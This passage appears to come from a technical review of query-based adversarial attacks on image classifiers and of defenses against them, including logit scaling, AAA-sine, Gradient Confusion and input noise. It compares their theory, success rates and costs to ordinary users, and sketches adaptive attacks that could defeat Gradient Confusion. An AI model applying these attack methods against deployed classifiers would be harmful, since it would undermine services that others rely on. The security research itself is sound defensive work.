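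The ratio can mislead a random search when the third class's score changes. Suppose a step reduces the margin from 2.0 to 1.97 and the gap between the first and third classes from 4.0 to 3.9. The ratio rises from 0.500 to 0.505, so the attacker rejects a good step. Dividing by the average gap between the top class and many others would make the ratio steadier, and the random factor would still cancel.

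If a provider returns unrounded probabilities instead of logits, the attack works just as well, because the probabilities still reveal the differences between the scaled logits. Rounding makes the attack harder but not impossible. With logits of 5, 3 and 1 and four decimal places, the third class rounds to zero once the scaling factor m exceeds about 2.5. For factors from 0.5 to 10, about one answer in five would still give nonzero probabilities for all three classes, but for factors up to 1,000 only about one in 500 would. Many of those answers would also be too coarse to show a change of 0.03. Even without deliberate rounding, ordinary 32-bit numbers lose precision below about 10⁻³⁸, which the third class reaches when m is about 22. A wide range of factors therefore gives real protection only if the defender withholds the logits.

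### Gradient Confusion Defense

Gradient Confusion is deterministic, like AAA, but Javeri and colleagues also wanted it to control the direction in which the attacker moves the image. It therefore uses both the scores and the network's Jacobian, a table of how fast each logit changes with each pixel value.

The defender works through the following steps for each query:

1. Calculate how the true margin responds to each logit, which gives a list c with one entry per class. (The margin here is a difference between probabilities.) If J is the Jacobian, with one column per class, the true gradient is Jc.
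2. Write the gradient that the attacker will see as Jc̃, where c̃ depends on the probabilities the defender returns. The dot product of the two gradients equals c̃ · (JᵀJc), so the best c̃ for the defender points along −JᵀJc.
3. Search for probabilities that bring c̃ as close as possible to that target, while limiting the total change in the probabilities to 0.5.
4. Rescale the probabilities so that they add up to one, and correct the top class if it has changed.

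On ImageNet, the defender adjusts only 20 of the 1,000 probabilities before rescaling, to save computation.

The second step relies on the approximation that the altered logits change with the image in the same way as the original ones, although the defender solves a new problem for each query. Javeri and colleagues justify this approximation mainly by its results.

Even within this approximation, the defender cannot reach the target. The entries of c̃ always add up to zero, and only the top class has a positive entry. So the gradient the attacker sees always compares the top class with some mixture of the others, and the defender can change only the mixture. For example, if a network classifies an image as a cat and its second choice is a dog, the true gradient shows how to make the image less like a cat and more like a dog. The defender can change the scores so that the gradient points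 toward a truck instead of a dog, but it still points away from the cat.

This limits how far the gradient can turn. If the logits' gradients have equal lengths and are at right angles, the angle between the true and shown gradients is 45° when the mixture is spread over many classes and 60°, the maximum, when a single new class replaces the dog. Javeri and colleagues do not make this calculation, but their measurements roughly agree with it. On ten ImageNet images, the average angle ranged from 24.5° to 84.4°, and many were near 50°. Real logit gradients are not all at right angles, which would explain the larger values.

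When the shown gradient is 50° away from the true one, a small enough step against it still lowers the true margin, at 64% of the fastest possible rate, so the defense makes the attack less efficient but does not reverse its direction.

### What the sign-error theorem guarantees

For random search, theorem 4.4 gives a lower bound on the chance that a random probe changes the true and shown margins in opposite directions. When every answer comes from the defense, it is

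P(wrong decision) ≥ θ/π − (μd/√(2π)) (L/‖∇f‖ + L̃/‖∇f̃‖)

Here θ is the angle between the gradients, μ is the probe step and d is the number of pixel values. L and L̃ are the most that the true and shown gradients can change per unit of distance. For a very small probe, only θ/π remains, which is 28% at 50°. Input noise as large as the probe step causes errors about as often, but an attacker can average those errors away.

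A lower bound is the right kind of result for a defender, unlike the upper bounds that Qin and colleagues proved for random noise. But the theorem subtracts a term that grows with image size. With 150,000 pixel values, μ = 0.01 and an angle of 50°, the bound is positive only if the two gradients together change by less than about 0.2% of their lengths over the probe distance. A network's gradient is unlikely to be that steady, and the shown gradient comes from a separate optimization for each image, so the theorem probably guarantees nothing at realistic step sizes.

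Theorem 4.3, on attacks that estimate gradients, has a different problem. It gives an upper bound on the size of the true gradient during the attack. Javeri and colleagues argue that the defender should raise this bound by making the dot product of the two gradients strongly negative, but the average angles they measured are all below 90°, where the dot product is positive. If the defender never returns the true scores, as they recommend, the bound becomes infinite and rules out no outcome.

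### Results within 1,000 queries

Javeri and colleagues tested 1,000 images per dataset with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.05 and at most 1,000 queries per image, a tenth of the usual budget. The table shows attack success rates.

| Network | Defense | Bandit | Square Attack | SignHunter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | none | 98.0% | 99.4% | 99.0% |
| | Random Logit Scaling | 25.1% | 47.3% | 21.1% |
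| | AAA-sine | 38.1% | 43.4% | 32.1% |
| | Gradient Confusion | 28.1% | 30.7% | 14.5% |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | AAA-sine | 22.3% | 26.7% | 15.1% |
| | Gradient Confusion | 21.9% | 33.8% | 21.4% |

Gradient Confusion was clearly the best of the three against Square Attack and SignHunter on CIFAR-10. Under an ℓ2 limit of 1.0, Square Attack succeeded against it on only 4.2% of images. But on the ImageNet transformer, AAA-sine did better against both attacks. On ResNet-50, Gradient Confusion had the lowest attack success rates for Bandit (35.7%) and SignHunter (20.2%), while AAA-sine had the lowest for Square Attack (47.1%).

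The small budget probably matters more on ViT-B/16 than on ResNet-18. Successful Square Attacks on the defended ResNet-18 took only 11 queries on average, so most of them broke easy images almost at once. On the defended ViT-B/16 the average was 257, which suggests the attack was still making progress late in its budget. More queries would probably have raised the 33.8%.

To explain these results, Javeri and colleagues tracked the angle between the gradients during 100 steps of Square Attack on ten CIFAR-10 images. The average stayed between 25° and 28° for Gradient Confusion but settled at 8° to 10° for AAA-sine. The AAA-sine figure is hard to reconcile with the defense's design, because its curve slopes the wrong way over roughly two-fifths of each interval, where the angle should be close to 180°. The measurement may therefore not capture how the returned scores change between neighboring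 images, which would also make the angles for Gradient Confusion uncertain.

### Adaptive tests that did worse than the ordinary attack

Javeri and colleagues then ran two adaptive versions of Square Attack on the ViT-B/16. One averaged ten answers per image and the other reversed direction after ten failures in a row. They ranked each defense by the higher of the attacker's two success rates, which was 40.53% of images against AAA-sine, 36.19% against Random Logit Scaling and 30.12% against Gradient Confusion.

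But ordinary Square Attack succeeded on 33.83% of images against Gradient Confusion on the same network. Both adaptive versions succeeded less often, at 24.04% for averaging and 30.12% for reversal. A fair worst case has to include the ordinary attack, which reduces Gradient Confusion's lead over Random Logit Scaling from about six points to just over two. With 1,000 images, a gap of two points could easily be chance.

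Neither adaptive attack, averaging or reversal, targets what Gradient Confusion does. Averaging removes random noise, but this defense adds none, so the attacker uses ten queries to get the same answer ten times. If the limit of 1,000 queries applied, the averaging attack was equivalent to an ordinary Square Attack with 100 queries. Reversal corrects a slope that points backward, but here the slope points about 50° away from the true direction, so reversing it would leave the attacker about 130° away.

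A better adaptive attack would use scores that the defender has not distorted. On ImageNet, the defender leaves 980 of the 1,000 probabilities unchanged apart from the final rescaling, which cancels in any ratio between two of them. An attacker could pick one of those classes and push its probability up relative to the others. These comparisons would stay exact until the class came close to the top, where the defender would probably start to adjust it. This would be a targeted attack, so it might still take many queries. Javeri and colleagues did not test this attack or any other that uses something besides the margin they designed the defense to distort.

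## What the defenses cost ordinary users

A provider usually can't tell which queries come from attackers, so most of these defenses act on every query. An honest user may get a wrong label, a misleading confidence score, a different answer when they resend the same image, or a slower and more expensive service. The effect depends mostly on where the defender intervenes.

Adding noise to the image or to the network's internal features can change the label. In the running example, input noise with ν = 0.01 typically moves the margin by 0.03. An image with a margin of 2.0 keeps its label, but one with a margin of 0.03 gets the wrong label about 16% of the time. A defense that changes the scores afterwards without changing the top class avoids these errors, but it returns a false margin, a false confidence or both. Logit noise can cause both problems, because it alters the scores and may change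 which one is highest.

### Wrong labels

Qin and colleagues found that adding input noise of ν = 0.02 lowered accuracy from 96.60% to 93.60% for a WideResNet-28 on CIFAR-10, and from 74.90% to 73.00% for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, this nearly doubled the share of misclassified images, from 3.4% to 6.4%.

In their July 2026 comparison, Dashtbani and colleagues found the following losses, in percentage points:

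| Network | Input noise, ν = 0.01 | Input noise, ν = 0.02 | Logit noise | Feature noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.78 | 3.44 | 0.44 | 0.64 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 0.11 | 0.51 | 0.35 | 2.99 |
| WideResNet-28, CIFAR-10 | 1.06 | 3.95 | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.9 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 0.2 |

Random logit scaling did not reduce accuracy. Input noise of 0.02 reduced the WideResNet's accuracy by almost eight times as much as VGG-16's, so a provider has to measure the loss on its own network.

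Doubling the noise more than doubled the loss of accuracy on every network. Byun and colleagues saw the same pattern. Their ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 was 91.34% accurate without noise, 91.33% with ν = 0.001, 90.57% with 0.01 and 87.56% with 0.02. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the accuracies at the same four settings were 76.13%, 76.10%, 75.47% and 73.91%.

Noise with ν = 0.01 changed the label of 2.1% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images, but accuracy fell by only 0.8 points, probably because noise also corrects some mistakes. If images are about as common just on the wrong side of a boundary as just on the right side, the corrections and new errors nearly cancel when the noise is small, and the net loss grows roughly with the square of ν. The drop in accuracy therefore understates how many users get a different label because of the defense.

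A provider who wants heavier noise can first train the network to tolerate it. In Gaussian fine-tuning, Qin and colleagues add random noise to the training images and train the network for another 50 passes through the data. At a noise level of ν = 0.05, the fine-tuned networks were 92.40% accurate on CIFAR-10 and 71.15% on ImageNet. In CIFAR-10 tests by Zimmer and colleagues, that much noise lowered accuracy by 13 points without fine-tuning.

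Whether the heavier noise is worth the lost accuracy depends on the dataset. Compared with noise of 0.02 on the original network, it lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy by another 1.2 points and raised Square Attack's failure rate by 26 points. On ImageNet, it lowered accuracy by another 1.9 points and raised Square Attack's failure rate by less than five points, although it raised NES's failure rate by more.

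Defenses that are supposed to keep the label sometimes change it. Javeri and colleagues found that AAA-sine lowered accuracy by 0.1 points on a CIFAR-10 network and 0.3 points on an ImageNet ResNet-50. This is probably because AAA computes its scores with an optimizer that does not strictly enforce the original top class. Gradient Confusion corrects any such change before returning an output, and it did not reduce accuracy.

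### Distorted confidence

A confidence score is useful if it matches how often the network is right. Expected calibration error measures the mismatch. It is calculated by grouping predictions with similar confidence, finding the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaging the gaps, weighted by group size. An error of 0.03 means stated confidence is off by three percentage points on average.

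Dashtbani and colleagues measured calibration error for a ResNet-18 on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. They also measured the Euclidean distance between the original and returned probabilities, which can be at most 1.414.

| Defense | Calibration error | Average distance | Largest distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.0268 | | |
| AAA-sine | 0.0220 | | |
| logit noise | 0.0263 | 0.024 | 1.075 |
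| feature noise | 0.0267 | 0.028 | 1.19 |
| input noise, ν = 0.01 | 0.0302 | 0.033 | 1.354 |
| logit scaling, 0.5 to 10 | 0.0401 | 0.022 | 0.68 |
| logit scaling, 0.5 to 1,000 | 0.0448 | 0.027 | 0.791 |
| input noise, ν = 0.02 | 0.0454 | 0.087 | 1.413 |

With input noise of 0.02, the largest distance is almost the maximum possible, which can happen only if the noise changed a nearly certain answer for one class into a nearly certain answer for another. Such cases must be rare, since the average distance is 0.087, but a user who relies on high confidence gets no warning of them.

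Random scaling damages the confidence scores more than is apparent from its calibration errors. The undefended network was right on 95.53% of the images, so a system that always reported 100% confidence would have a calibration error of 0.0447. The two wider ranges of factors, up to 100 and up to 1,000, both produced errors of 0.0447 to 0.0448. With these settings, a user therefore learns almost nothing from the scores about which predictions to trust. The calibration error is still small because the network is seldom wrong. On an ImageNet network with 76% accuracy, always reporting 100% confidence would give an error of about 0.24.

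Dashtbani and colleagues acknowledge that random scaling can be a problem in medical applications, where people act only on predictions with high confidence. Suppose a clinic accepts predictions above 90% and sends the rest to a doctor. If only two classes matter and the true confidence is 60%, random scaling with factors from 0.5 to 10 would push the reported confidence above 90% about 48% of the time. With factors up to 1,000, it would do so more than 99% of the time, and the doctor would never see most of the uncertain cases. Dashtbani and colleagues suggest that such users may need further calibration or a different distribution of factors.

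AAA-sine has a lower calibration error than the undefended network because it adjusts the scores toward a corrected confidence while falsifying the margin. Chen and colleagues, who proposed AAA, present the improvement in both defense and calibration as new. But a provider can make the same correction without the defense, so the fair comparison is with a calibrated network that has no defense.

Calibration error is also computed from only the top class, so it doesn't measure the harm AAA does to users who need the margin between the top two scores. Images unlike anything in the training data tend to have a small margin, which helps to identify them. AAA-sine can show a true margin of 1 as 4.64 and a true margin of 5 as 1.36. A user who rejects images with margins below 2 would then keep the doubtful image and reject the clear one.

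Gradient Confusion changes the scores most. For each of 1,000 ImageNet images, Javeri and colleagues added up the absolute changes in all the class probabilities. The average total was 0.58 for Gradient Confusion, compared with 0.33 for random scaling, 0.28 for AAA-sine, 0.26 for logit noise and 0.11 for input noise of 0.01. Half of each total is the probability that moved between classes, so Gradient Confusion moved 29 percentage points per image on average. If all of that came from the top class, a confidence of 88% would fall to 59%.

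The average change of 0.58 exceeds the defense's intended limit of 0.5, and the largest change was 1.25, probably because the defense applies the limit before it rescales the probabilities and corrects the top class. The smallest change was 0.07, so the defense altered all 1,000 answers, whereas each of the other defenses left at least one almost unchanged.

Random scaling distorted the scores less than most other random defenses on CIFAR-10 but more than all of them on ImageNet. The two teams measured distance differently, but the difference between the datasets probably explains more of this. Multiplying the logits hardly changes a top probability that is already close to 100%, as most are on CIFAR-10, and ImageNet networks more often give lower top probabilities.

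### Answers that change when a user asks again

If input noise of 0.01 changes 2.1% of labels, two submissions of the same image will disagree at most 4.2% of the time. The provider may not notice, because newly correct and newly wrong labels balance out over many images. In Byun and colleagues' five runs with this noise, overall accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.09 points.

Disagreements occur mostly on images near a boundary, so noise hinders attackers more than it hinders most users. During four label-only attacks on CIFAR-10, the same noise changed the label on about 25% of queries, more than ten times the rate for ordinary images. But an honest user whose image is near a boundary gets answers as unreliable as the attacker's. Like the attacker, the user can send the image several times and take a majority vote, but must pay for every query.

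With random scaling, the confidence changes instead, so in the clinic example the same scan could go to a doctor one day and bypass review the next.

Deterministic defenses give the same answer to the same image, but they can give very different scores to nearly identical images. With Dashed Line Defense, for example, a tiny change to an image can cut the shown margin by more than half. Someone who photographs the same object twice could see the scores change a lot for no visible reason.

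### Computing time, storage and training

Neither input noise nor random scaling noticeably slows the service. AAA takes longer because it solves an optimization problem for each answer. It adjusts only the scores, so the network doesn't need to run again. Still, Dashtbani and colleagues warn that the delay could matter where predictions must be immediate, as in a car on a highway.

Javeri and colleagues report that Gradient Confusion adds about 15% to the time per prediction. This seems low, because the defense requires computing how the logits change with each pixel value. Computing even one such gradient usually takes about as long as classifying the image.

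Pools of models require far more training and storage. To answer 5,000 test queries per dataset, Amich and colleagues prepared five pools of ten networks, or one retrained network for every 100 queries. On CIFAR-10, eight or nine networks in each pool also went through adversarial training, which is slower than ordinary training because it generates attacks along the way. If a new network lost too much accuracy, the system started again with smaller changes to its parameters. The provider must also store the pools until they are needed.

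Amich and colleagues call this renewal "relatively expensive". At the 2018 price, a provider would earn $2.40 from a pool that expires after 1,000 queries, and that would have to pay for training ten networks. The provider could afford the training only by keeping each pool in use much longer, which would weaken the defense.

### Defending only the uncertain answers

*Closing the Gap*, by Zimmer and colleagues, proposes a way to spare most honest users the effects of a defense. The provider first runs the network normally. If the top probability is at least a threshold τ, the user gets the ordinary answer. Otherwise, the provider applies a defense such as input noise, random cropping or JPEG compression and returns the new answer. The defense is always off at τ = 0 and on for practically every image at τ = 1.

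Training rewards a network for giving the correct class a probability close to 1, so most ordinary images get high confidence. Zimmer and colleagues found that 90% of correctly classified CIFAR-10 images had a confidence above 90%. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, and on ImageNet, 80% had a confidence above 50%.

An attacker looking for the decision boundary has to query images the model is uncertain about. At the boundary, two classes tie for the highest probability, and neither can exceed ½ because all the probabilities add up to 1. Label-only attacks send most of their queries near the boundary.

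This argument is weaker for attacks that use scores. An attacker who starts from an image with 99.9% confidence has a margin of about 6.9 if only two classes matter. With τ = 0.8, the defense switches on when the margin falls to 1.4, so the attacker gets exact scores for the first 80% of the way to the decision boundary. The attacker can also tell from the scores roughly where the defense begins, and try to cross the remaining distance in one large step. Zimmer and colleagues say their method works best against label-only attacks, the only kind they tested.

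The table shows their results for PopSkipJump, the label-only attack designed for random answers, against input noise of 0.05. "Withstood" is the share of 100 correctly classified images for which the attack failed.

| Noise applies to | CIFAR-10, clean accuracy | CIFAR-10, withstood | CIFAR-100, clean accuracy | CIFAR-100, withstood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no images | 95% | 47% | 60% | 15% |
| confidence below 0.5 | 95% | 44% | 58% | 23% |
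| confidence below 0.8 | 94% | 59% | 53% | 38% |
| confidence below 0.9 | 93% | 54% | 50% | 33% |
| confidence below 0.97 | 87% | 64% | 48% | 38% |
| all images | 82% | 71% | 46% | 46% |

On CIFAR-10, a threshold of 0.8 recovers 12 of the 13 points of accuracy otherwise lost to the noise and keeps about half of the added protection. But a provider could instead use less noise. Noise of 0.02 on every image gave the same 94% accuracy and withstood 53% of attacks, six points fewer than the threshold did. With 100 images, that difference could easily be chance.

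Zimmer and colleagues tried 11 thresholds with six noise levels and highlighted the best combinations, which makes lucky results more likely to stand out. The JPEG compression results show how unstable the measurements are. At one quality setting on CIFAR-10, the share of images that withstood the SurFree attack rose from 40% at a threshold of 0.7 to 67% at 0.8, fell to 44% at 0.9, then rose to 83% at 0.97.

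Adversarial training defended against PopSkipJump better than any of these settings. In the same comparison, one adversarially trained network was 91% accurate on CIFAR-10 and withstood 83% of attacks, but the provider has to train such a network specially.

The confidence threshold also concentrates the remaining loss of accuracy on users with difficult images, who were already getting the least certain answers. With a threshold of 0.9, CIFAR-10 accuracy fell by about two points overall. Only about one in ten correctly classified images scored below that threshold, so roughly a fifth of those must have lost their correct label.

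This group is large when a network is often unsure. On CIFAR-100, a threshold of 0.8 lowered accuracy by seven points, compared with one point on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, noise of 0.05 lowered accuracy from 81% to 79% with a threshold of 0.5 and to 76% when it applied to every image. The noise also helped the attacker, lowering the share of images that withstood PopSkipJump from 97% to 94% with the threshold and to 91% without it. Zimmer and colleagues explain that with so many classes, noise more easily pushes an image into a wrong one, and any wrong class is enough for an untargeted attack.
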